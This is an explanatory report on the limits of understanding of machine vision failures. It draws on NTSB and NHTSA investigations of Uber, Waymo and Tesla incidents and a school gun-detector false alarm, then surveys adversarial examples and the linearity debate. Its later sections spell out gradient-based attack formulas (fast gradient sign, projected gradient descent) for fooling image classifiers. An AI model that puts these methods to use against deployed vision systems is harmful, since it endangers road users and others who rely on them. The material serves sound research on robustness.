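# Why the perception failures of deployed AI systems are only partly understood

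## What machine vision systems do and what it means to understand their failures

Machine vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images. Cars use it to brake for pedestrians, medical software to mark suspicious areas on scans, cameras to match faces, and robots to sort parts. In each case, a perception system turns sensor data, mostly camera images, into a description of what is present, such as a stop sign, a tumour or a person crossing from the left. Current perception systems rely on neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. These networks learn their behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by people.

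Machine vision systems do well on ordinary pictures. Deep learning (training networks with many layers) cut the error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from 26 percent to under 3 percent, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus study by an expert committee. But these systems sometimes misread a scene that any person would read correctly, either because someone deliberately altered the input or because the situation was unusual. Researchers can often explain in general terms why this happens, but they usually cannot predict which pictures will cause a failure, and they do not know how to build a system without such failures.

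### From an image to an output

A digital image is a list of numbers. Image networks commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for the amounts of red, green and blue. That makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so each image is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Nearly all the points in that space look like television static, and recognisable photographs take up a tiny part of it.

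Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov (2025), in *A decade of adversarial examples*, a survey, give the textbook account of what happens to the list. The basic unit of a network, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function φ:

y = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of φ returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Without φ, any stack of neurons would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. A layer is a set of neurons that all work on the same input, and its outputs, called activations, become the input of the next layer. Image networks often use convolutional layers, which slide one small set of weights across the whole picture, so a vertical edge produces the same response in the top left corner as in the middle.

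The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into percentages by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 for "stop sign", "speed limit sign" and "billboard" become 67, 24 and 9 percent. The percentages always add up to 100, even when the picture shows something that belongs to none of the classes, so a sign classifier without a "none of these" option will label a horse as some kind of sign. A result of 67 percent can be read as a two-in-three chance of being right only if someone has checked that answers with that percentage are right about that often.

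The weights come from training. Developers start with random weights and a training set, a collection of images paired with correct labels. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the correct label. Backpropagation calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. The computer repeats this on different batches of images. Trusov and colleagues point out that the procedure isn't guaranteed to find the best possible weights, though it works well in practice.

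The loss function contains no reference to octagons or the word STOP, so a network can come to rely on any property of the image that lowers the loss, whether or not a person would consider it relevant. The National Academies committee concludes that engineers have a written functional specification for a conventional component but only a set of examples for a learned one, and no set of examples covers every input. When a network misreads a sign, there is no faulty line of code to find, because the same arithmetic produces both its right and wrong answers.

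Developers test the finished network on labelled images held back from training and report the share it gets right, which is called test accuracy. This figure is an average over images from the same source as the training set.

A classifier is only one part of the system that drives a car. A detector draws boxes around objects and labels them, and tracking software links the boxes from successive frames into one object with a position and a speed. Another module predicts where the object will go, and a planner chooses a path. Many vehicles also use radar, or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The tracker can correct a mistake in a single frame by using other frames, but a mistake can also have larger effects in later stages. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its perception system switched between the labels "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown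 object", which delayed the braking.

### Four kinds of failure

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong while a person still gets it right. An edge case is a naturally occurring situation, rare or absent in the training data, that the system handles wrongly, such as an overturned lorry whose roof faces the traffic. In a sensor fault, the data is already bad when it reaches the network, for example because there is mud on the lens or low sun has washed out the image. In a planning error, the system perceives the scene correctly but makes the wrong decision, such as pulling out even though it has a cyclist's position and speed right.

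Sensor faults and planning errors are serious engineering problems, but they are not especially mysterious. Failures on adversarial examples and edge cases are more puzzling because the image contains everything a person needs to interpret it correctly. In fog or at long range, the image may not contain enough information. The National Academies committee distinguishes ambiguity in the visual signal from imperfections in the learned system that interprets it. If a person could not read a sign in the same photograph either, the failure is due to the signal.

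Adversarial examples and edge cases are less distinct than their definitions suggest, because the same image can be either, depending on intent. In 2018 researchers showed that carefully designed stickers on a stop sign could make a model classify it as a speed limit sign. If someone had put the same stickers in the same places without meaning to fool a model, the result would count as an edge case, though the pixels and the arithmetic would be identical. Intent matters when estimating how often such failures will happen, and it also affects which failures a publication covers. For example, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes, leaves ordinary inaccuracy outside its scope.

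### Explanation, prediction, prevention

"Understanding" a failure can mean at least three things: explaining why it occurred, predicting which inputs will cause it, or preventing it. Any of these can be achieved without the other two.

In an invented case, a delivery van with camera-based speed control passes a 30 km/h sign and reads it as 80. Engineers recover the frame and find that the shadow of a branch closes the open side of the 3, so that it resembles an 8. When they erase the shadow with an image editor, the network reads 30, and when they paint it back, the network reads 80 again. This causal test gives them good evidence that the shadow caused the error. They then paint the same shadow onto 500 other photographs of 30 km/h signs, and the network misreads 140 of them and reads the rest correctly. The engineers cannot tell in advance which photographs it will misread, and they have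 no way to fix the problem.

Suppose nobody investigates, but a driver notices that the van misreads this sign at about four o'clock on every clear October afternoon. She can predict the next failure, but she doesn't know what causes it and can't prevent it.

Or suppose that the manufacturer, for unrelated reasons, retrains the network on a million more photographs of signs, and the misreading disappears before anyone has noticed it. The manufacturer has then prevented the failure without predicting or diagnosing it. It could also limit the harm without preventing the misreading, by taking speed limits from a digital map instead of the camera. The van would then drive at 30 while its network still read the sign as 80.

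The engineers' explanation still helps with prediction. It implies that a sign with that shadow has a 28 percent chance of being misread (140 in 500), far higher than the chance for an ordinary sign. Much practical knowledge about vision failures seems to be like this, in that it identifies a group of suspect inputs but not which of them will fail. Explanations found only after a failure also need the sort of test the engineers ran with the image editor, because a picture that a system got wrong nearly always has something odd about it, and the oddity need not be the cause.

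Predicting failures can mean forecasting how often a system will fail or identifying which inputs it will fail on, and the two are easily confused. If a network makes 300 errors on 10,000 new photographs, its developers can expect roughly 300 errors, give or take about 50, on the next 10,000 from the same source. This forecasts the error rate well but does not identify any of the pictures the network will get wrong. Similarly, a life insurer knows fairly well how many of its sixty-year-old customers will die this year, but not which ones. Predicting a particular failure means identifying beforehand a picture that the system will get wrong. The prediction must also be selective, because a method that flags every picture catches every failure without separating the failures from the successes.

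Even a forecast of the error rate holds only while the images come from the same source. It becomes unreliable under distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The National Academies committee gives the example of a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then moved to a hospital with a very different mix of patients. Cases that were rare at the first hospital are common at the second, and the error rate rises.

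Test accuracy is an even less reliable forecast when an attacker searches for images that the system gets wrong, instead of drawing images at random. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that a standard network correctly classified 94.78 percent of unaltered images from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, but 0 percent once an attacker could change the images slightly. Nearly every image the network classified correctly was therefore very similar to one it would misclassify, and the test accuracy did not show this.

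### The argument that understanding is partial

The claim that researchers only partly understand these failures rests on three premises:

1. A few general mechanisms account for most failures.
2. Knowing these mechanisms does not identify the inputs that will fail.
3. No known intervention removes the failures.

If all of them are true, researchers can explain a good deal about failures, predict failure rates under stable conditions, and make failures rarer but not eliminate them.

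The mechanisms behind edge-case failures are better understood than those behind attacks. The National Academies committee traces the errors of learned vision to four fairly uncontroversial causes: gaps in the training data, a tendency of learning methods to favour common cases over rare ones, reliance on spurious correlations, and mistakes in the human labels. Its example of a spurious correlation is a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for bears.

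No such list exists for adversarial examples. Salvatore and colleagues write that "no consensus has yet been reached on why they exist", and Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, also find no widely accepted explanation. Both groups propose their own explanation, which gives them some reason to describe the question as open. The better evidence of disagreement is that their theories differ. One concerns the geometry of the set of images that a network assigns to a class, and the other concerns the way a network packs many properties of an image into too few dimensions. The candidate mechanisms are few and broad, but nobody has settled how much each one contributes.

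Engineers can understand how a vision system works without knowing which inputs it will get wrong. The National Academies committee asks researchers to invent components that report a measure of uncertainty for each input, such that low uncertainty guarantees high accuracy, and components that detect inputs outside the range they can handle reliably. Engineers would not need these if they could already tell which images would fail. They also cannot check a large vision network against a formal definition of correct behaviour, because nobody knows how to define, in terms of pixels, an image that contains a car. They therefore have to rely on testing, which measures how often the network fails.

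Researchers usually measure progress in removing these failures by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs a model still classifies correctly after the strongest known attacks within a stated limit on the size of the change. The committee found that the best results on RobustBench, a public benchmark for defended networks, were not much above 70 percent, which is far above zero but leaves more than a quarter of the images open to attack. Trusov and colleagues judge that defences which work against specific attacks fail easily against others, while defences that come with a mathematical proof cover only small changes and tend to reduce accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues add that many mitigations are based only on experience and lack provable guarantees. The committee also says of failures without an attacker that "perception systems built with ML will never be perfect".

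The committee found that, as of the end of 2024, machine-learned components fell short of safety-critical standards. The statistical assumptions behind them discount rare events, and nobody can guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions. The committee compares an ImageNet accuracy of 97.0 percent, from a 2019 paper, with the error rate of one in a billion that safety engineers commonly require. The 3 percent error rate is thirty million times higher. In the National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*, an account of a webinar, the committee's chair, George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, remarks that machine learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent. The comparison is rough, because mislabelling a photograph is not equivalent to causing a crash, but it does show that the network alone supplies little of the required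 reliability. The committee expects engineers to close the gap with additional sensors and fault detection around the network.

People can understand a system without being able to predict what it will do. Physicists understand a coin toss but cannot predict the result, because nobody can measure the throw precisely enough. The comparison only partly fits a neural network, because anyone who has the network's weights can compute its output exactly for any image. However, they do not have the right answer to compare it with, which for a new image has to come from a person or another sensor. They also lack a description of the network, shorter than the full calculation, that would let them predict its errors. This looks more like a shortage of theory than a shortage of data. Such a description may not exist, in which case the understanding would stay partial however long people worked on it.

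## What investigations of deployed systems have established

After an accident, investigators can often recover what a perception system output moment by moment. Four American cases show how much they can learn from such records: a fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018, driverless Waymo taxis that passed stopped school buses in 2025 and 2026, Tesla crashes in poor visibility, and a snack bag that set off a gun alarm at a school. Misread images contributed to some of these failures, though perhaps not all, and it takes some work to tell which.

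### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 mph when a woman pushing a bicycle crossed the road ahead of it, outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system tracked her until the collision. But it kept changing its label for her, and each time it also changed its forecast of her path.

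| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane |
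| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of following the lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. As the NTSB explains, Uber had designed the software to disregard an object's past positions whenever its label changed. Each time the software relabeled a woman walking across the road, it therefore treated her as a new object with no known motion. When a label lasted long enough for the software to record new positions, it combined them with the goal of a car or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the lane.

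At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian, but by 1.2 seconds there was no longer room. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms, and had ruled out full braking when the car could no longer avoid the crash. Uber relied on the safety driver to step in, but she had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

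The NTSB explained the wrong forecasts well. It traced them to a particular design rule, and anyone who knew the rule could have predicted that the software would misjudge a moving object whose label kept changing. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes. The investigation therefore made it possible to explain, predict and prevent this part of the failure, at least in hindsight.

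The NTSB writes that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalkers. This explains why the system did not predict that she would cross better than it explains why it never labeled her a pedestrian. It does not explain why the system used lidar data to label her a "vehicle" 4.2 seconds before impact and a "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds. People pushing bicycles across dark roads may have been rare in the training data, or the bicycle frame may have dominated the lidar returns, but these are guesses.

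A correct label might also have helped less than expected. Uber's software did not assign a goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either. It could use such a person's speed to predict a crossing only if it classified her as a pedestrian continuously, and a correct label that arrived late would have erased her tracking history, as any other change of label did.

Two claims about what would have prevented the crash need similar care. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). Even if this is right, it concerns a single scene that Uber's engineers already knew in detail. Volvo, the car's maker, simulated its factory-fitted emergency braking, which was inactive while Uber's system was driving. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed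 to under 10 mph in the other three. However, the simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it is good evidence of the value of braking but provides very little evidence about whether Volvo's system would have recognised her.

### Why logs show the label but seldom the reason

The times, speeds, labels, predicted paths and planned manoeuvres in the Tempe log are all outputs of the system. The reason for each label lies in the network's internal calculations, but engineers who rerun the network on the saved sensor data get only a long list of numbers whose meanings nobody has identified.

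To find out why a classifier assigned a label, investigators would have to experiment. In the Tempe case, they could have deleted the bicycle from the recorded scene, changed the woman's distance or her angle to the car, and rerun the classifier after each change to see which one produced "pedestrian". This kind of test requires the original model and a realistic way to edit lidar and radar data as well as images. Outside investigators need the manufacturer's cooperation to use the model. In Tempe, Uber supplied a playback of the sensor data at the NTSB's request, and investigators built their timeline from the sensor systems' output.

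Rules that people wrote are much easier to investigate. The rule that dropped past positions had an author and a purpose, and investigators could read it and work out its effects. This may bias their findings, because when a crash involves both a bad rule and a puzzling label, they will explain the rule and only list the label, whichever mattered more. Safety agencies also have little reason to investigate the labels further, since they can recommend that a car cope with wrong labels without knowing what causes them.

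### School buses and a fix that did not end the incidents

Texas and other US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta came out of a side street, stopped beside such a bus, and then drove around the front of it and down its whole left side while students were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation that October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which describes the incident. The agency had one report at the time, but it judged that similar incidents had probably happened already, partly because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. The Austin school district in Texas soon reported 19 such incidents since the start of the school year, according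 to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025).

Waymo gave two different explanations for its cars' failures around school buses. In October 2025, a spokesperson said that the car in Atlanta had approached from an angle at which the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, so the cameras could not have captured them, as ConsumerAffairs reported in *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*. In December, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles. Its filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), attributes the problem to a rule that the cars should avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release dated 20 August had changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions, and afterwards a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way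 and drove on to clear the path.

Both explanations could be true, since they may concern different incidents. The recall report dates the first known event to the day of the Atlanta incident but doesn't name a city. The timing gives some support to the report's diagnosis, because Waymo says the rule about priority vehicles predated the August release and the behaviour appeared only with that release. The diagnosis also implies that the cars had recognised the buses, because otherwise they would have had no reason to wait or make way for them.

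Waymo installed a correction on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. KSAT quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying the updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers in this important area." Carrier Management (2025) reported that the Austin district complained in a letter of 20 November that five incidents had occurred that month after Waymo said it had updated its software. Those five are weak evidence against the correction, because some of the cars involved may not have received it yet, but later incidents are stronger evidence.

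*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the NTSB's preliminary findings on an incident in Austin at about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, in clear daylight. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five non-Waymo cars also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

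This incident does not fit the recall diagnosis. The NTSB's account includes no calculation about blocking the bus, and the car moved after a person gave it a wrong answer. The software may have had low confidence in its reading of the lights, or it may routinely ask for confirmation. Either way, the car had stopped and flagged a scene that deserved a second look, which is roughly the ability that the National Academies committee asked researchers to develop. How selective the software was depends on how often the cars send the same prompt about buses they have read correctly. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and the open questions concern the human assistant as much as the car. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about such remote operators.

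On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to examine whether the December recall had been adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's filing as stating that "a majority of incidents occurred after the ... remedy date". NHTSA also wants to find the causes of those later incidents, and it has not yet made a finding. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

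The fact that a majority of the incidents came after the fix is not necessarily as bad for Waymo as it sounds, because the period after the fix was much longer. About nine weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software in mid-September and the end of the repair, and about fifty weeks between the repair and the query. If the cars had kept passing buses at a constant rate, about 85 percent of the incidents would have come after the fix. A majority of 55 percent would mean the weekly rate fell by more than three quarters, while 95 percent would mean it more than tripled. The public cannot tell which is closer, because NHTSA's published filing conceals the total, as the blog Bot Mutiny points out in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). School holidays, changes in fleet size and closer attention after the recall would also affect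 the figures. Waymo's measure is imperfect too, since a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation and pursues it, and schools close for the summer.

The later incidents show that the fault Waymo corrected was not the only reason its cars pass school buses, but they do not show that Waymo's diagnosis was wrong. The priority rule may have caused the incidents of September and October, and the update may have corrected it, while cars kept passing buses for other reasons, such as an assistant's mistake. The update may also have corrected the rule in some situations and missed others, or Waymo may have misjudged the original cause. Someone with access to the logs could distinguish these possibilities by checking, for each later incident, whether the software had again calculated that the car was in the bus's way.

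An end to the incidents would not have proved the diagnosis either. The update that corrected the priority rule also made other changes to how the cars behaved around stopped school buses, and any of the changes could have been responsible. The imaginary engineers who erased a shadow and painted it back learned more because they changed one thing at a time. Companies that release software to a whole fleet have good reasons to improve several things at once, but doing so makes it hard to tell which change fixed a problem.

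Waymo also had trouble finding the remaining failures by testing. A school official lent the company a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and it tested two of its cars there for four hours. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," the official said, according to testimony submitted to the Oregon Legislature. Engineers knew which kind of scene was causing trouble and could stage it, but they still failed to find or correct every version that would go wrong on the street.

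### Poor visibility and a snack bag

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's camera-based driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human driver supervises. The agency had reports of four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. It set out to examine whether the software could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately. Opening the case did not establish why the crashes happened, so it reached none of the three grades of understanding.

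If glare has completely hidden a pedestrian in a camera image, no improvement in how the system interprets that image will reveal them. But the system could still slow down, as a person does when they can't see the road, if it detected that its view was too poor to rely on. Detecting the glare is itself a perceptual task. To determine the cause of one of these crashes, an investigator would have to judge from the original frames whether the pedestrian was discernible, then check whether the software had registered the loss of visibility and how it responded.

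On 20 October 2025, a gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student holding an empty bag of crisps. The system, made by Omnilert, searches the school's camera footage for weapons and passes possible matches to human reviewers. According to the principal's letter to families, the school system's security staff reviewed the alert, confirmed that there was no weapon and cancelled it. Not realising that they had cancelled it, the principal contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Police arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed the student.

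Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a perception failure. The system reported a possible gun where there was none, and people who looked at the alert could tell. The fright and the handcuffs, however, resulted from poor communication between people who already knew there was no gun. Omnilert maintained that the process had worked as intended. This claim has some basis, because a detector of this kind computes a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it miss fewer guns but flag more harmless objects, such as crisp packets, so its operators expect some false alarms and rely on reviewers to catch them.

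None of this explains why the detector scored the bag so highly. The shape of the student's hand, the folds in the foil and the angle of the camera are all plausible reasons. Someone would have to edit the frame and rerun the detector to find out.

### When a failure counts as a perception failure

One way to decide whether perception caused a failure is to ask whether the outcome would have changed if the system's description of the scene had been correct and everything else had stayed the same. In the crisp packet case, it clearly would have. In Tempe, it probably would have, provided the label had been correct from the start and had stayed correct. But the outcome in Tempe might also have changed if the labels had stayed wrong and the software had kept the woman's past positions. Both faults were necessary for the crash, and there is no sensible way to say how much each contributed.

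The pause before emergency braking governed how the system responded to hazards, but Uber introduced it because the system sometimes reported hazards that did not exist. Unreliable perception therefore contributed to the crash even in the second when the system finally had the woman's position right.

Whether the fault behind the school bus recall was perceptual depends on what a description of the scene includes. If it includes only objects, positions and signals, the cars may have described the scene correctly and then acted on a bad rule. If it also includes what other road users are about to do, the cars were wrong to conclude that the bus was trying to move and that they were blocking it, and the failure looks perceptual again. This report uses the narrower definition, which places the recalled fault in prediction and planning. Someone using the broader one would classify the same incidents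 differently, even if they agreed on the facts.

Manufacturers do not always specify whether a failure was one of perception or planning. In June 2026, Waymo decided on a recall over its cars' behaviour around construction zones on freeways. In its filing, published by NHTSA (2026), the company said that the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. The first would be a planning error and the second a perception failure, and the wording leaves open which occurred. Waymo limited the danger by restricting freeway driving until it could identify the root causes. According to a later version of the filing, also published by NHTSA (2026), the company began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Another recall, of 3,791 vehicles, which NHTSA (2026) also published, concerned a car's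 response to a hazard it had perceived, because the car could detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping.

Counts of perception failures based on recall records are unreliable, and could be too high or too low. In some cases that look like perception failures, the car had detected the obstacle correctly. Some actual perception failures may also be reported as faulty rules, because manufacturers write their own recall reports and can fix a rule and declare the matter closed far more easily than they can show that a classifier will never again mistake a person for a vehicle.

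## Adversarial examples and the facts an explanation must cover

If the field fully understands any vision failures, it should be those caused by adversarial examples. Researchers who study them have the network, its weights and as many images as they want. They can cause a failure on demand, and they routinely rerun the network on altered versions of an image, changing one thing at a time. Crash investigators seldom get to do this with the scene a perception system misread.

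Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a wrong label of their choosing, and they found a barely visible one for every network and image they tried. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". Such changes were far more harmful than random noise. On MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, a network still got about half the digits right when random noise had made them hardly readable. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

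### The definition and the search

Let x be an image, c its true class and f(x) the class a network assigns to it. A change δ produces an adversarial example if

f(x + δ) ≠ c and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

and the true class of x + δ is still c. The expression ‖δ‖, the norm of δ, measures the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget. Most studies use the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10 a common budget is 8/255. Image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets every value move up or down by at most 8.

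The third condition is the hardest to check because no formula gives the true class of an altered image. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that the usual definition assumes that small changes leave the true class alone. They also call norm-based budgets highly limited as a model of real threats, since an attacker who puts a sticker on an object does not make tiny changes to every pixel. They defend such budgets for their precision, and because a network that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too. However, robustness within these budgets does not guarantee robustness to more realistic attacks.

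Nobody can check every permitted change to an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and with a budget of 8/255 each can take up to 17 values, so a single image has roughly 10^3,780 altered versions. Researchers can therefore measure robust accuracy only against the attacks they already have. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the measured accuracy is an upper bound, because a better attack may later lower it.

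The worst case is worth studying even for systems nobody wants to attack. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that fails once in a billion trials with one that never fails. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the difference, but a deliberate search for failures might reveal it.

The search reuses the machinery of training. Backpropagation can just as easily hold the weights fixed and calculate how the loss would respond to a small increase in each pixel value. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, uses this information once:

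δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, c))

Here J is the loss, ∇ₓJ is the list of its slopes with respect to the pixel values, and "sign" replaces each slope with +1 or −1. Each pixel value goes up by ε if that raises the loss and down by ε otherwise.

The slopes change as the image changes, so iterative attacks take many smaller steps of size α and recalculate the slopes after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, c)))

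The clip function pulls back any pixel value that has moved further than ε from the original or has left the permitted range. The whole procedure is called projected gradient descent and is the standard iterative attack. To get a particular wrong label, the attacker lowers the loss for that label instead of raising it for the right one. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) describes changes within a common limit of 3/255 as virtually imperceptible to people.

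Anyone with the weights can therefore produce an image that the network will misread. The attacker knows it will be misread only because the search has already run the network on it. The formulas still give engineers no way to tell from a photograph alone whether the network will misread it.

### The linearity argument

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets scattered through the space of images, and compared them to the rational numbers among the real numbers. A real number picked at random is almost never rational, but there are always rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. They did not explain why training would create such pockets.

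Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause, that deep networks are too linear. Many people had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity. Their argument starts with a weighted sum of n pixel values. If an attacker raises every pixel value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every one that has a negative weight by ε, each change increases the sum. If the average size of a weight is m, the total increase is ε · m · n.

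For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528. With weights of size 0.001 and a budget of 4/255, the score rises by about 0.0157 × 0.001 × 150,528, or 2.4. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is ε · m · √n, or about 0.006. The aligned change is nearly 400 times as effective as random noise of the same size. The classifier in the earlier example gave "stop sign" a score of 3 and "speed limit sign" a score of 2. Adding 2.4 to the second score would raise its share from 24 percent to nearly 80 percent, while adding 0.006 would raise it by a fraction of a percentage point.

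The argument explains why adversarial examples can exist without exotic structure in the network, and why random noise so rarely produces them. It also led directly to the one-step attack, which is exactly optimal for a two-class linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with ε = 0.25, a large perturbation that still leaves the digits easy to read. A simple linear classifier got 99.9 percent of the altered digits wrong. A deeper network got 89.4 percent wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its mistakes. A combination of twelve networks, which should have cancelled out the quirks of any one of them, still got 91.1 percent wrong.

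They also tested a much less linear model, a radial basis function network, which gives a confident answer only for inputs close to patterns it has stored. It got 55.4 percent of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2 percent, compared with 60.6 percent on ordinary digits. This fits the argument well. But such networks perform poorly when images vary in ordinary ways, and attempts to train deeper versions that resisted attack failed because the networks could not fit even their training data.

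### Objections to linearity

Iterative attacks, which recalculate the slopes at each step, do considerably better than one-step attacks. If a network responded linearly to its input, the slopes would be the same everywhere and recalculating them would gain nothing. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that the one-step attack produces error rates of around 63 to 69 percent on ImageNet for budgets between 2/255 and 32/255. In a linear model, a budget sixteen times as large would shift the score sixteen times as far, so the error rate should have climbed steeply. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) used an iterative attack with a budget of 32/255 and reduced the accuracy of the networks they had optimised it against to zero. They used broader categories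 than the full ImageNet list, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the assumption more directly. Networks whose neurons return either their sum or zero divide the space of images into regions and respond linearly within each one. If the linear account were strictly true, an image and its one-step adversarial version would lie in the same region. The study found that they don't, and that a network's response bends more often along the attack direction than along random directions. It concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. That conclusion seems right for the strict version. But many slight bends can still add up to a nearly straight line, and Goodfellow and colleagues had already found long, almost straight stretches when they plotted a network's scores along the attack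 direction. The findings therefore don't rule out the looser claim that many small aligned changes add up.

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) dispute the basis of the argument. They accept that the shift in the score grows with the number of pixels, but point out that the score itself grows in the same proportion. To test this, they trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s in the original 28-by-28-pixel MNIST images, and again in versions enlarged to 200 by 200. The larger images had about fifty times as many pixels, but fooling the classifier on 99 percent of them took about the same average change per pixel, and the altered digits looked much the same.

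Their second objection is that some linear classifiers have no adversarial examples. They created two classes of image, both with random noise in the left half. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise and rely on the right half. Moving an image from the black class along the attack direction turned its right half grey and eventually white, at which point a person would also say that the class had changed. The linearity argument can't be used to predict which classes will behave like this and which will be vulnerable.

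They also doubt that linear classifiers and deep networks suffer from the same problem. Fooling a linear classifier on MNIST takes a plainly visible change, which makes sense because it looks roughly like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. The changes that fool deep networks on photographs are nearly invisible and look like meaningless speckle.

The first objection is weaker than it looks, because enlarging a picture adds pixels that mostly repeat their neighbours. It does show that more pixels don't by themselves make a classifier more fragile. The advantage of an aligned change over a random one grows with the number of pixels, from a factor of 28 for the small digits to 200 for the large ones. Linearity therefore explains quite well why attacks succeed where noise fails, but it doesn't explain why deep networks misclassify images after such tiny changes.

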